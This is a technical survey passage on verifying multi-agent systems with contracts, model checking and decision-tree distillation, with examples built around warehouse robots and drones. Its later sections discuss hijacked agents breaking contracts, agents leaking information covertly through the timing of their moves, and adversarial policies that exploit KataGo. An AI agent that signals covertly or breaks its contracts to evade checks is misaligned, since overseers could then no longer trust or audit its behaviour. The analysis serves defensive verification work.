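Now assume that B never enters an occupied crossing. The crossing starts empty, and two robots can be inside only if one enters while the other is there. The proof rules this out for A and the assumption rules it out for B, so there are never two robots inside. This is a simple contract, which states what an agent assumes about the others and what it guarantees if they comply.

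The conclusion is only as reliable as the assumption about B. Suppose B complies with the contract in 99.9% of encounters in which it arrives and finds A inside. If breaches are independent, the chance of at least one breach in 1,000 encounters is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Reducing that chance to 1% would require B to breach the contract only about once in 100,000 encounters. Showing a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 test encounters without a breach. Real breaches would probably cluster, so the 63% is only a rough guide.

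An engineer who replaces some agents can treat the remaining learned agents in three ways:

- As adversaries that may take any action. The proof then holds whatever they do, even if an attacker controls them. But many useful properties become impossible to prove, or hold only if the symbolic agent is extremely cautious.
- As parties to a contract. This makes much more provable, but someone has to make sure that the learned agents comply.
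- As neural networks, with their actual weights in the model. This needs no assumption about how they behave, but the computation grows so quickly that it is practical only for a few small networks over a few steps.

### Agents that may do anything

Strategic logics express what a group of agents can achieve against everyone else. The best known is alternating-time temporal logic (ATL). Its central formula, ⟪Γ⟫φ, means that the agents in group Γ have a joint strategy to enforce φ "regardless of the behaviour of the other agents", as *Formal Verification of Debates in Argumentation Theory* (2019) puts it. For the crossing, one could write

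⟪A⟫ □ ¬(A inside ∧ B inside),

where □ means "always" and ¬ means "not". The formula says that A can ensure that the two robots are never inside together. It is true, because A can stay out forever. If we also require A to get its shelf across, the formula becomes false, because B can drive in while A is crossing. With both robots in the group it is true again, but this shows only that a safe joint strategy exists. B's network may not follow it.

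The formula is more informative about a symbolic agent that is already deployed. If the agent's policy allows only one action in each situation, and the model gives the agent only that action, then "A can enforce this" means the same as "A's policy does enforce this, whatever the others do".

Such checks take a lot of computation when agents see only part of the situation. For ATL*, a more expressive version of the logic, the time needed can grow at least exponentially with the size of the model. In *ATL\*AS*, Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli (2025) introduced a checker that handles sets of states together instead of listing them one by one. It outperformed earlier tools on infinite runs, and checking finite runs took considerably less computation than checking infinite ones. They tested it on synthetic benchmarks and a cybersecurity scenario.

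Another option is to prove less about the agent. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) checks one symbolic agent at a time against every combination of perceptions it could receive. It replaces the property "nothing bad ever happens" with "the agent never believes that something bad happens". For robot A, the corresponding result would be that it never enters a crossing it believes to be occupied. This holds whatever B does, and proving it requires no model of the warehouse.

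A proof about one robot doesn't show that the robots never collide. Dennis and colleagues say that their guarantees cover the system's decisions, not the external effects of those decisions. To get a result about the whole system, they add assumptions about the environment as separate logical statements and combine the proofs about individual agents by deduction. Anyone reading the final proof can see what it assumes about B, whereas the same assumption could easily go unnoticed in a large model of the whole warehouse.

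### What a contract has to say

The crossing contract worked because the robots took turns. If they move at the same time, both can still enter an empty crossing and collide, so the contract must also specify which robot gives way.

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) reduces this problem to two agents that each choose 0 or 1. Choosing 1 can represent entering the crossing, and 0 waiting. Only the combination (1, 1) is unsafe, and the team earns most from (1, 0). If each agent may take only actions that are safe whatever the other does, both must always wait, so the team cannot get (1, 0). If the second agent promises always to choose 0, the first can safely choose 1.

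Adalat and colleagues write promises in temporal logic, so a promise can depend on the situation. For example, B could promise to wait whenever A is at the entrance. A promise to always wait would be useless in a warehouse, since B has deliveries to make too.

Often each agent's promise depends on the other's, and this circular reasoning can fail. Suppose each robot promises to enter the crossing eventually if the other does. If both wait forever, neither has broken its promise, but nothing gets delivered. Safety properties are those that an agent can violate only at a definite moment. For these, circular reasoning is sound if each agent keeps its promise at the next step whenever all agents have kept theirs so far, because then there can never be a first violation.

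An earlier method by Brorholt and colleagues avoided circular reasoning by ordering the agents and letting each rely only on the promises of those before it. Adalat and colleagues instead check all the promises together against a finite model of the environment. They build a library of contracts that pass this check, and the agents learn which one earns the highest team reward. A shield for each agent blocks actions that would break its promise, so nobody has to trust the networks to comply. The method can find the best safe behaviour only if the library contains a contract that allows it.

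Contracts can also make agents easier to replace. *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) splits a team's task into contracts that don't name an agent. Each contract specifies a subtask, a time limit, a required probability of success and a small state machine that tracks progress and coordinates with the other subtasks. Any agent that meets a contract can take over its subtask without changes to the other agents.

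Klukas and Neary's main example is a maze in which a knight, a rook and a king press coloured plates to open gates, so that the king can reach a throne. The team has to press the yellow plate twice. The first time, only the knight can get there, because it can jump over walls. The second time, the rook presses it while the knight holds down the blue plate. The two presses count as separate events, so different agents can be responsible for them.

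The teams succeeded in 100% of final evaluations on three tasks, with five training runs each. This is an observed success rate, so it has the same limits as any other test result. If a task has three subtasks in a row, and each succeeds at least 99% of the time from every situation it might start from, the team succeeds at least 97% of the time. To use this bound, someone still has to establish the 99% rate for each subtask.

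The theory also assumes that an agent without a current subtask can stay idle without interfering with the others. This is true in the maze, where pieces can share a cell, but it would be false at the warehouse crossing, where a parked robot blocks everyone else. An engineer would have to add a rule about where idle robots may stop.

*Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes a contract in which each of two agents assumes that the other will meet its specification with at least a certain probability, and guarantees a minimum probability of meeting its own. If each fails in at most 1% of runs, both succeed in at least 98%, even if the failures are related. The engineer has to check what counts as a run, because a 1% failure rate per encounter is far worse than 1% per year.

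### Too many joint states

Model checking exhaustively searches a system's possible states. If each of n agents has k local states, the system can have up to kⁿ joint states. Three robots with 20 local states each have at most 8,000 joint states, but ten such robots can have about ten trillion. Replacing networks with small trees simplifies each agent's decisions but doesn't remove this problem, because the robots can still be in as many combinations of positions.

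In *Practical Model Reductions for Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, Jamroga and Kim (2023) tested a tool that removes details from a model before the search begins. They used a model of a postal election to check that the authority never receives more ballots than it sent out and never sends more voting packages than there are voters. One reduction removed each voter's memory of the vote cast and some information about how the packages were delivered.

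| Voters | States in the full model | States after the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 18 |
| 3 | 10,891 | 838 |
| 5 | 5.1 million | 42,100 |
| 6 | Out of memory | 290,000 |
| 8 | Out of memory | 14 million |

Jamroga and Kim used a 32-bit model checker, so a newer version with more memory would probably handle larger models. But each additional voter made the full model about 22 times larger, so 22 times as much memory would allow only one more voter. The reduction lowered this factor to about seven, which helps a great deal, but the model still grows exponentially with the number of voters.

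Removing details from a model can change which runs are possible, so the tool can produce two kinds of reduced model. One is an over-approximation. If we remove the battery level from a model of the crossing, the over-approximation includes everything the robots could do at any battery level. If none of its runs puts two robots inside the crossing at once, no run of the original model does either. A run that does put two robots inside may be a false alarm, because it could depend on a battery being full and empty at the same time.

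An under-approximation includes only behaviour that the original has, so any collision in it is a real possibility, but finding none doesn't prove that the original is safe. Under-approximations are therefore useful for finding faults rather than for proving safety, which is the purpose of over-approximations.

The user has to choose which details to remove, and a poor choice leaves the question unanswered. In the election model, the over-approximations gave a definite answer in every case that fitted into memory. In a second test, with AI agents that share what they have learned, the reduction raised the limit from five agents to seven, including one attacker. Jamroga and Kim fixed the attacker's strategy in advance, so that result doesn't cover an attacker who behaves differently.

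### Verifying the networks in the team

Engineers who don't want to assume anything about the learned agents can include the agents' neural networks in the proof. Alessio Lomuscio and colleagues at Imperial College London have worked on this for several years. *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that use neural networks for perception and explicit rules for choosing actions.

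They modelled two aircraft on a possible collision course. Each has a warning system made up of nine networks, with seven hidden layers of 45 units each, and its pilot chooses from the accelerations that the current warning permits. One property was

⟪own⟫ Xᵏ safe,

which means that the pilot of the first aircraft has a strategy that makes the situation safe after k steps, whatever the other pilot does. Each step lasts one second. The method turns the networks, the rules and the motion into a set of linear constraints, some with whole-number variables, and a solver then looks for a counterexample.

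The computing time varied a lot with the starting position. For one position, the fastest of three versions of the method took less than a tenth of a second for one step, about three seconds for two, and over 16 minutes for three. No version finished four steps within an hour. From two other positions, one version completed five steps in under ten seconds. Five steps cover only five seconds of flight, which is a short part of the encounter, since the model began 25 seconds before the aircraft would lose horizontal separation.

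*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) extended this kind of work to networks with memory. Its task closely resembles cooperative navigation, in which Milani and colleagues tested their trees. The teams had two or four agents, each with two recurrent layers of eight units. Hosseini and colleagues verified or refuted properties with time limits of up to nine steps, and the running time grew almost exponentially with the limit. The properties concerned whether the first agent reaches a target and stays there, or keeps returning to a target, and did not cover collisions.

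Hosseini and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide every property that has no time limit for such systems. Some individual cases are still easy. They proved in about ten seconds that a single agent, controlled by a small recurrent network, keeps a pole balanced forever if the pole starts upright in the centre and the physics is replaced by a linear approximation.

Other methods reach larger teams by narrowing the question or exploiting similarities between agents. *Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies* (2024) computes which states can lead to a collision for a pair of agents with a learned policy, and its demonstrations include systems of up to ten agents. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) addresses teams of any size by reducing the problem to checking a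 limited number of agents, and tests this on a guarding game.

Replacing some of the learned agents should make these calculations easier, since each symbolic agent leaves one fewer network to analyse. For now, even a two-agent proof can become difficult after a few steps when a network has dozens of units per layer. *A Neurosymbolic Approach for Safe Multi-Agent Systems*, a project funded by the US National Science Foundation, starts from the view that symbolic verification "does not scale" to teams with learned components. It proposes to verify simpler substitute models and estimate their errors statistically.

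### Drones that talk to one another

Farooq and Iqbal applied a similar idea to networks that communicate. In their task, three, five or seven drones search a 20-by-20 grid for three stationary targets. A drone can detect a target up to two cells away and sends one of 128 possible messages to the drones within eight cells. These messages affect what the other drones do, so an engineer can't predict one drone's behaviour by studying it alone.

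The verification has four steps:

1. Describe each drone's situation with up to 50 features, such as the distance to the nearest target and the messages received. This matters a great deal, because trees that used only the raw observations had a fidelity of 78.2%, compared with 97.9% for the full set.
2. Fit a decision tree to 100,000 decisions that the networks made in 1,000 episodes.
3. Translate the trees into a model for PRISM, a model checker for systems with random behaviour. All the tests become whole-number arithmetic, so "distance at most 3.5" becomes "squared distance at most 12".
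4. Use PRISM to calculate the probability of each property, and compare the most important results with simulations of the original networks.

The full model for a large team would have too many states, so Farooq and Iqbal check collisions one pair at a time. Two drones could have about 9 × 10¹⁵ joint states, but only about 160,000 are reachable, few enough for PRISM. The probability that at least one pair collides is at most the sum of the probabilities for the separate pairs. Verification took 52 minutes for teams of five, which have ten pairs, and nearly four hours for teams of seven, which have 21.

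These are the main results for five drones. The simulations ran for 10,000 episodes.

| Property | Required | Tree model | Networks in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | At most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Boundary violation | At most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Safe distance kept throughout | At least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Deadlock | At most 2% | 0.8% | Not reported |
| Team stays in contact | At least 90% | 94.3% | Not reported |
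| All targets captured | At least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Coordinated capture | At least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% |
| Distinct roles | At least 75% | 68.8% | Not reported |

Farooq and Iqbal reported comparisons for three of the five safety properties, and on those the trees and networks differed by no more than 0.6 percentage points. The gap was larger for teamwork, at 4.4 points for capturing every target.

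The weakest part of the argument from individual drones to the team is the model of the neighbours. To check one pair, PRISM still needs a model of what the other drones do. Farooq and Iqbal treat them as random processes and estimate their behaviour from another 1,000 simulated episodes. They sort situations into 48 types, four of which never occurred in those episodes. This is much less cautious than allowing the neighbours to do anything. It isn't a contract either, because nobody has shown that the drones will keep behaving as they did in the sample, and a hijacked drone would not.

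Farooq and Iqbal don't claim a guaranteed upper bound, but their estimate of the possible error contains a mistake. They allow for an error of 0.08 percentage points per pair, or 1.68 points for 21 pairs, and say that the total would remain well below the 1% limit. Adding 1.68 points to the 0.41% they calculated for seven drones gives about 2.1%, which is above the limit. The true error is probably much smaller, because the 0.08 seems to be the change in the whole team's result when they halved the sample, so multiplying it by the number of pairs overstates the error. For three drones, they could also check the whole team at once, and got 0.10%, compared with 0.12% from adding up the pairs.

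The results on capturing targets also conflict, and the paper doesn't explain why. One property requires that the drones capture at least three targets with a probability of 70% or more, and the paper counts it as satisfied. Another requires that they capture all the targets within 200 turns, and it fails at 43.8%. But there are only three targets and every episode ends by turn 200, so as defined these are the same event. The conflict doesn't directly affect the collision result, but it is a good reason for someone else to rerun the models.

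The method would be more reliable if the trees controlled the drones, because the model could then omit the random errors it adds to each tree's decisions to account for the tree's imperfect match with the data. Without those errors, the calculated collision probability falls from 0.3% to 0.25%. The engineer would have to re-estimate the neighbours' behaviour from flights controlled by the trees, or replace the estimates with contracts. Farooq and Iqbal suggest a contract under which a drone sends an "avoid" message with at least 90% probability whenever another drone is within three cells.

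Communication through a fixed set of messages made verification easier. Two other designs let the drones send continuous numbers, which Farooq and Iqbal had to sort into 128 groups before PRISM could use them. Fidelity then dropped to about 85%, and verification took three to four times as long. A team that expects to verify its agents later may want to restrict them to a fixed set of messages before training starts.

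### Does security compose?

Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, argue that security is non-compositional: "Individually safe agents can compose into unsafe systems." Their reasons are that agents have private information, small disturbances can spread through a network, a group can develop aims or abilities that its members lack, and the shared environment that lets agents cooperate also gives attackers a way in. The paper mainly covers agents built on large AI models that communicate freely, and it deliberately includes threats that few people have yet observed in practice.

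The collision between two robots that enter an empty crossing together shows that, even for very simple agents, a proof about each agent doesn't guarantee that the system is safe. Each robot counted as safe only because the definition of safety ignored simultaneous entry. Proofs about individual agents can still add up to a proof about the system when engineers use contracts, because they choose the individual promises so that, together, they imply the property they want.

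Contracts are less reliable against an attacker. If someone takes control of B, its promise no longer holds, and neither does any guarantee that depends on it. For a security-critical property, the engineer should therefore treat any agent that an attacker might control as an adversary, and use contracts only among the rest. For example, a robot at the loading gate could check a recipient's identity itself instead of assuming that another robot has done so. Its guarantee would then hold even if an attacker took control of the other robot.

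Attackers can also use connections that the contract leaves out. A contract about the crossing doesn't cover the charging station, so a hijacked robot could occupy the charger until the others run out of power, even though every promise about the crossing would still hold.

Secret communication is harder to deal with. Suppose A knows what is in a parcel and tells B by entering the crossing on an even turn for jewellery and an odd turn for books. Every run satisfies the crossing contract. Detecting the leak requires comparing runs with different parcels, but contracts like those of Adalat and colleagues apply to each run separately. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warn that such signals can be indistinguishable from ordinary behaviour, even to an observer who sees every message.

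Replacing A with a symbolic agent can help in this case. If A's policy is deterministic and none of its inputs depends on what is in the parcel, its movements can't reveal the contents. An engineer can check this by going through the inputs the tree uses. The check has to include indirect clues, because if the tree uses the parcel's weight, A's movements could still reveal whether the parcel holds jewellery or books.

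## Does a proof about the copy hold for the original, or the reverse?

When a tree replaces a robot's network, a proof about the tree is enough, but anything that tests and certificates had shown about the network has to be shown again for the tree.

If the network stays in service and people use the tree only to analyse it, the network's track record still applies. A proof about the tree then helps only if there is a limit on how differently the tree and the network can behave.

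### The simplest bound

Suppose the tree and the network are both deterministic, so each responds to a given state with the same action every time. Suppose also that both runs start from the same state and that the same random events, such as wheels slipping, happen at the same moments in each. The runs are then identical until the tree and the network first choose different actions. If a collision happens in one run but not the other, they must have chosen different actions at some step before it.

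Let ε be the probability of a disagreement at one step, averaged over the T steps of a run. The probability of at least one disagreement is at most the sum of the probabilities for the separate steps, which is T·ε. For any event E that can happen during the run,

|P(E with the tree) − P(E with the network)| ≤ T·ε.

If the tree and the network disagree in one decision out of a thousand (ε = 0.001) and a run has 100 steps, their accident rates can differ by as much as 0.1. A proof that the tree never has an accident then shows only that the network has one in at most 10% of runs. If the warehouse allows one accident in 10,000 runs, this bound is a thousand times too high. Likewise, if the network's true accident rate is 1 in 10,000, it follows only that the tree's rate is at most 10.01%.

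Without more information, the bound can't be much tighter. If disagreements are independent, about 9.5% of these runs contain at least one. If every disagreement happens at an occupied crossing, where the tree waits and the network drives on, each one causes a collision. The T²ε bound of Ross and colleagues follows from the same reasoning, since a copy deviates from its expert with probability at most T·ε and can then lose at most T. VIPER's performance bound doesn't help here, because it concerns average reward and doesn't apply to the trees VIPER produces.

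### Where to measure the disagreement

An engineer can measure ε only on the states that the tree visits or on those that the network visits. Either set works because the first disagreement occurs in the same state in both runs. Suppose the two disagree only on crossing cells, which make up one in 1,000 cells of the floor, and every 100-step trip passes through one of them. Sampling the floor evenly gives ε = 0.001 and a bound of 0.1. But on real trips they disagree once every 100 steps, so ε is 0.01 and the bound is 1, which rules nothing out. The training data from DAgger or VIPER are unsuitable for the same reason, since they mix states from many earlier trees.

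Measuring on the tree's runs has the practical advantage that engineers never have to give the network control. If the tree is provably safe, they can let it drive and record what the network would have done.

To show with 95% confidence that the tree and the network disagree in at most one run in 10,000, engineers need about 30,000 runs without a disagreement. But 30,000 accident-free runs with the network in control would put the same limit on its accident rate directly, without a tree or a proof. Using the tree is therefore worthwhile mainly when testing the network would be dangerous, or when engineers want one bound that applies to many kinds of event.

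In a team, the disagreements of all the agents add up. Farooq and Iqbal state the bound for a single tree and call it "vacuous", because their ε of 0.021 over 200 turns gives 4.2, and a probability cannot exceed 1. For all five drones, the bound would be 21.

Every disagreement between the tree and the network has to be counted, even in open space, because one that is harmless at the time can put a drone on a different route, which may lead to a collision later. Only 7% of the disagreements happened when a drone was within two cells of another, but counting just those would still give 0.29 per drone, against a permitted collision probability of 0.01. Farooq and Iqbal relied instead on simulations of the original networks, which are evidence about the networks with or without a tree.

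### VIPER's trees and their experts

Bastani and colleagues report that the neural network for their simplified Pong does not lose from the starting position where the 31-node tree does. The network's good record would therefore have been misleading evidence about the tree copied from it.

This doesn't show that the network was safer overall, because Bastani and colleagues can't tell whether it loses from other positions. The repaired tree is the better choice for a safety-critical job, but only because someone checked it after extraction and it now has a proof, while the network has only good test results.

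In cart-pole, neither the tree nor its neural expert was stable, so there was no stability guarantee to transfer between them. An iterative linear quadratic regulator then replaced the neural expert. This classical controller uses a model of the physics to plan 50 steps ahead, and it is stable at least under a linear approximation of the physics.

This stability didn't automatically carry over to the new tree, so Bastani and colleagues had to prove it again. They compared their method with one that checks states exhaustively, the only approach they knew of in 2018 that could prove stability for neural networks. After more than ten minutes, the exhaustive method had covered a region with 10⁻¹⁵ of the volume that theirs covered for the tree.

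The change of expert suggests that an engineer who will need to prove a particular property of the copy should choose an expert that already has that property, because extraction is unlikely to add it.

The robustness results for Atari Pong compare the tree with a separately trained network, not with its expert. The expert reads images, so a certificate about small changes to pixels would not apply directly to the tree, which reads seven numbers.

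### What survives from the original's record

The accident rate measured in the network's tests doesn't apply to the tree, but engineers can reuse part of the test data. Suppose the network has completed 10,000 recorded runs without an accident. An engineer feeds the observations from those runs to the tree and finds that in 9,900 of the runs it would have chosen the same action at every step. Those 9,900 runs also count as accident-free for the tree, because the tree would have produced them too.

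In a simulator that can repeat the same random events, the engineer can rerun the other 100 runs with the tree and get complete results for all 10,000. Nobody can exactly repeat conditions on a real warehouse floor, so there the tree's results for those 100 runs remain unknown, and it might have failed in up to 1% of the sample. This method also requires the other robots to keep the policies they had during the recordings.

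**Robustness certificates** for the network don't carry over to the tree. A certificate may show that the network keeps choosing "wait" for every sensor reading within 0.3 cells of the true one. The tree may also choose "wait" at the true reading but switch to another action 0.1 cells away. However, a verifier can quickly check the tree's own robustness.

A barrier function is a safety certificate that is zero or positive inside the safe region and negative outside it. The original agent's barrier function can be reused for the tree because it describes states, but engineers need a new proof that the tree's actions never lead out of the region.

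Suppose the safe region contains every position at least one cell from an occupied crossing. The engineer checks whether any leaf's action in the tree can take the robot from inside the region to outside it. If none can, the tree has the same guarantee as the network. Otherwise, the engineer knows which leaf to repair. The function may depend on how the other robots move, so replacing one of them can invalidate it.

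Many networks will have no such certificate to transfer. Delgrange notes that methods for learning certificates, like shielding, either need a reliable model of the environment or don't scale to large problems.

Whether a regulatory approval lapses when the controller is replaced depends on how the regulator's rules classify the change. An engineer should plan for a new assessment, because the regulator judged evidence about the old controller's decisions. Much of the supporting material may still be usable, including the hazard list, the specification, and the brake and sensor tests. The proof about the tree could strengthen the new application, but the regulator would still have to examine its assumptions.

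### Distillation with a measured error

The Pong proof relied on exact equations of motion. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, address the case where nobody has such equations. Their method learns a model of the environment and measures how far the model is from the real thing. It uses runs of a trained network to learn three things together:

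- An encoder, itself a neural network, that assigns every real state to one of a limited number of coarse states.
- A model that gives the reward for each action in each coarse state, and the probability of each next coarse state.
- A distilled policy that chooses actions from the coarse state alone.

Labels such as "unsafe" are part of the coarse state, and the encoder copies them exactly, so it can't map an unsafe real state to a safe coarse state. A model checker can then calculate how likely the distilled policy is to fail in the model. The resulting agent is only partly symbolic because it still needs the encoder to run.

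The theory uses bisimulation, a strict form of equivalence. Two states are bisimilar if they have the same labels and rewards, and if each action takes them to each group of bisimilar states with the same probability. A real state and its coarse version seldom match this well, so Delgrange and colleagues use a distance instead. This distance is zero for bisimilar states and otherwise measures the largest difference between the two states in any property that a chosen logic can express.

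They can't calculate this distance directly in an unknown environment, but they can limit it with the transition loss L. This is the average gap between the model's probabilities for the next coarse state and the real ones, from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for a complete mismatch. The average covers the states that the distilled policy visits in the real environment. For the probability of reaching an unsafe state, they prove that

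average difference between model and reality ≤ γL / (1 − γ).

Here γ is the discount factor, so later failures count less. The formula closely resembles T·ε, with L in place of ε and γ/(1 − γ) in place of T. At γ = 0.99 the multiplier is 99.

Engineers estimate L by running the distilled policy. Getting within e of the true value with probability 1 − δ takes ln(4/δ) / (2e²) steps. Delgrange and colleagues chose e = 0.01 and δ = 0.005, which requires about 33,400 steps for 99.5% confidence. But the multiplier also applies to e. At γ = 0.99, even a measured loss of zero would allow a difference of up to 0.99. Reducing that to 0.01 would take about 330 million steps.

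The estimate can also be too high when the environment is random. If an action leads to either of two coarse states with equal probability and the model predicts exactly that, the true loss is 0 but the estimate is 0.5.

The first version was difficult to train. Without special measures, its encoder tended to put nearly all states into one or two coarse states, and training reduced L only indirectly. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023), in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, changed the training objective to include L itself, which made distillation up to ten times faster. They reported these results for γ = 0.99. The fourth column multiplies their losses by 99.

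| Task | Coarse states | Transition loss | Bound on the difference | Failure probability in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 512 | 0.40 | 40 | 3.2% |
| Mountain Car | 1,024 | 0.38 | 38 | 0% |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.65 | 64 | 0.2% |
| Lunar lander | 16,384 | 0.13 | 13 | 7.0% |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.54 | 53 | 3.5% |

Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so none of these bounds limits the real failure rate. The 2021 paper describes its losses, mostly between 0.2 and 0.6, as upper bounds on the difference in value, but it omits the multiplier in its formula. Certifying an accident rate of 1 in 10,000 at γ = 0.99 would require a loss of about one in a million.

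The failure probabilities in the table are discounted, so a failure at step 200 counts as only 0.13 of a failure. The undiscounted probability could be several times higher.

The models are probably much better than the bounds suggest. Delgrange and colleagues also compared the discounted reward that each model predicted with the average the distilled policy earned in the real task. The gap ranged from 0.04 for the lunar lander to 4.3 for the pendulum. If they scaled rewards to between −0.5 and 0.5, as the theory requires, the discounted total could range from −50 to 50, so these gaps are small. The distilled policies also largely matched the original networks' scores. But a model can predict average reward well and still be wrong about rare accidents.

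The bound has the same weakness because it averages over visited states. A related bound compares two real states that share a coarse state, and it is looser for states the policy visits less often. If a robot seldom meets a person in its aisle, the guarantee is therefore weakest for those encounters, when an accident would matter most.

Even a tight bound would not extend the proof to the original network. The bound compares the distilled policy in the model with the same policy in the real environment, and both papers state that the guarantees are "only valid for" the distilled policy. Training pushes that policy towards the original's behaviour, but the evidence that it succeeds is a comparison of scores. The method is therefore better suited to replacing a network than to certifying one that stays in use.

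### Extending the method to several agents

Delgrange and colleagues named multi-agent systems as future work in 2021. In 2026, Delgrange still presented verifiable guarantees over agents' joint behaviour as a goal. Delgrange also called current estimates of the model's error "conservative and often static", since they often assume that the data don't change.

*Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (2024) applies the approach in a setting with other moving agents. An agent crosses a grid of nine rooms that contain 11 adversaries in total. Rooms with a similar structure can share the same coarse states, so the agent needs four distilled policies, one for each direction in which it can leave a room, instead of 36. The error estimates have a margin of 0.01 at 95% confidence. However, the paper treats the adversaries as part of the environment, so it does not distill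 a team.

In a team, the transition loss for robot A depends on how B and C behave. If engineers replace B, A's environment changes, and they have to measure A's loss again even though A's policy hasn't changed. They could avoid this by treating the whole team as one agent, but three robots with 512 coarse states each, as in cart-pole, would have up to 134 million joint states.

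## What does a replaced agent lose against opponents and unfamiliar partners?

Suppose a warehouse has two gates and one guard robot, and each night a thief tries one gate. If the robot's network picks a gate by a fair coin toss, the robot stops half the attempts, even if the thief knows about the coin. If a decision tree replaces the network and always sends the robot to the north gate, a thief who notices will use the south gate and always get in.

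A policy that chooses its actions by chance is called a mixed strategy. Many learned policies are mixed, because the network gives each action a probability and the agent draws one. VIPER and MAVIPER put a single action at each leaf, so their trees lose this randomness, which security planners sometimes need. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe ARMOR, which James Pita and colleagues deployed at Los Angeles airport. ARMOR uses a model in which the defender commits to a randomised strategy and the attacker then responds as well as possible.

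The probabilities also have to be right, because a badly chosen mixture can be worse than a predictable guard. Suppose the goods behind the north gate are worth 3 and those behind the south gate are worth 1. A guard who stands at the north gate three quarters of the time loses 0.75 a night on average, whichever gate the thief picks. A guard who is always at the north gate can lose 1, and one who tosses a fair coin can lose 1.5.

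Randomness matters much less when nobody is trying to exploit the agent. If a team shares one reward and each agent can remember what it has seen, some set of deterministic policies does at least as well as any set of random ones. Most cooperative safety tasks are of this type, and a deterministic agent is easier to verify in them.

The exception is an agent without memory. If two situations look the same to it but need different actions, a deterministic agent can repeat the wrong action forever, while a random one eventually tries the other. This may explain a result in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026), which tested KEEP, a team of learned agents that defends a simulated company network. Scores are negative, and closer to zero is better. KEEP scored −187 when it drew its actions at random, as designed, and −552 when it always took the most probable action.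 The attacker followed a fixed script and could not learn to predict KEEP's actions, so predictability can't have caused the drop. Rice and colleagues don't explain it, but a tree extracted by copying a network's most probable action could lose performance in the same way.

### Probabilities at the leaves

An engineer can restore the randomness by storing a probability for each action at every leaf. To set these probabilities, the engineer needs the expert's own action probabilities as well as counts of how often the expert took each action in the training examples that reached the leaf. A leaf may mix states in which the expert always went north with others in which it always went south, and a tree built from counts alone would then choose randomly in states where the expert did not.

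Fidelity also stops working as a measure when the expert chooses at random. If the expert and a perfect copy each toss their own fair coin to choose between two gates, they choose the same gate only half the time, so fidelity is 50%. The engineer has to compare their probabilities of choosing each gate instead.

How hard verification is depends on the property. To prove that a robot never enters an occupied crossing, a verifier can ignore the probabilities and check every action that a leaf allows. This is easy for one decision but harder for many. With two possible actions at each of 40 steps, as many as the Pong proof covered, one starting position can lead to up to 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) action sequences instead of one. A solver doesn't have to list them all, but the proof must cover them. A property such as "the guard stops at least half of all attempts" also requires a tool that calculates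 probabilities, such as PRISM.

One compromise is to prove that each of several actions at a leaf is safe and let the agent choose randomly among them. The safety proof then holds for any probabilities, so the engineer can adjust them later without redoing it. But the thief must not be able to predict the choices. If a guard picks a gate by whether the minute is odd or even, the choices look random in the statistics, but a thief with a watch can work out which gate will be guarded.

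### Equilibrium and exploitability

An agent's best response is the policy that earns it the highest expected reward against the other agents' current policies. In a Nash equilibrium, every agent plays a best response, so none can gain by changing its policy alone. When the two gates are equally valuable, the guard and the thief each choose a gate at random in equilibrium.

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a policy's exploitability is how much worse it does against a best response than at equilibrium. The coin-tossing guard has an exploitability of zero. A guard who chooses the north gate 70% of the time stops only 30% of attempts once the thief switches to the south gate, so its exploitability is 20 percentage points. The tree that always chooses the north gate has an exploitability of 50 percentage points.

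Replacing an agent can also break an equilibrium between teammates. In this invented example, robots A and B arrive together at an empty crossing, and both receive the reward shown:

| | B enters | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A enters | −50 | 10 |
| A waits | 9 | 0 |

During training, the robots settled on A going first. This is an equilibrium, because either robot would lower the reward by changing its action alone. If A's new tree waits instead, B's best response is now to enter, for a reward of 9. But B's network still waits, so the team gets nothing.

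After a replacement, any claim that the team is at equilibrium therefore has to be established again for every agent, not only the new one. The original team may not have been at equilibrium either, since training doesn't guarantee it.

A symbolic agent makes exploitability easier to calculate. Once the guard's policy is fixed, the thief faces an ordinary single-agent problem. If the model has a manageable number of states, a model checker can find the thief's highest possible chance of success, and assuming that the thief sees everything makes the result an upper limit. For a large neural policy, researchers usually have to train an attacker and measure its success, which gives only a lower limit because a better attacker may exist.

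### Opponents trained to win

Neural policies can be very vulnerable to opponents trained to exploit them. In 2019, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries against simulated humanoid robots that had learned contests such as getting past an opponent. Some of the adversaries won by falling into strange postures that made the other robot's network choose poor actions, without physically blocking the robot.

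The same weakness exists in programs that play far better than people. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversaries against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. The adversaries won over 99% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead, and over 97% when it searched deeply enough to be superhuman. Training them took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Yet they lost to amateur players, so they had learned to exploit KataGo's blind spots rather than to play Go well.

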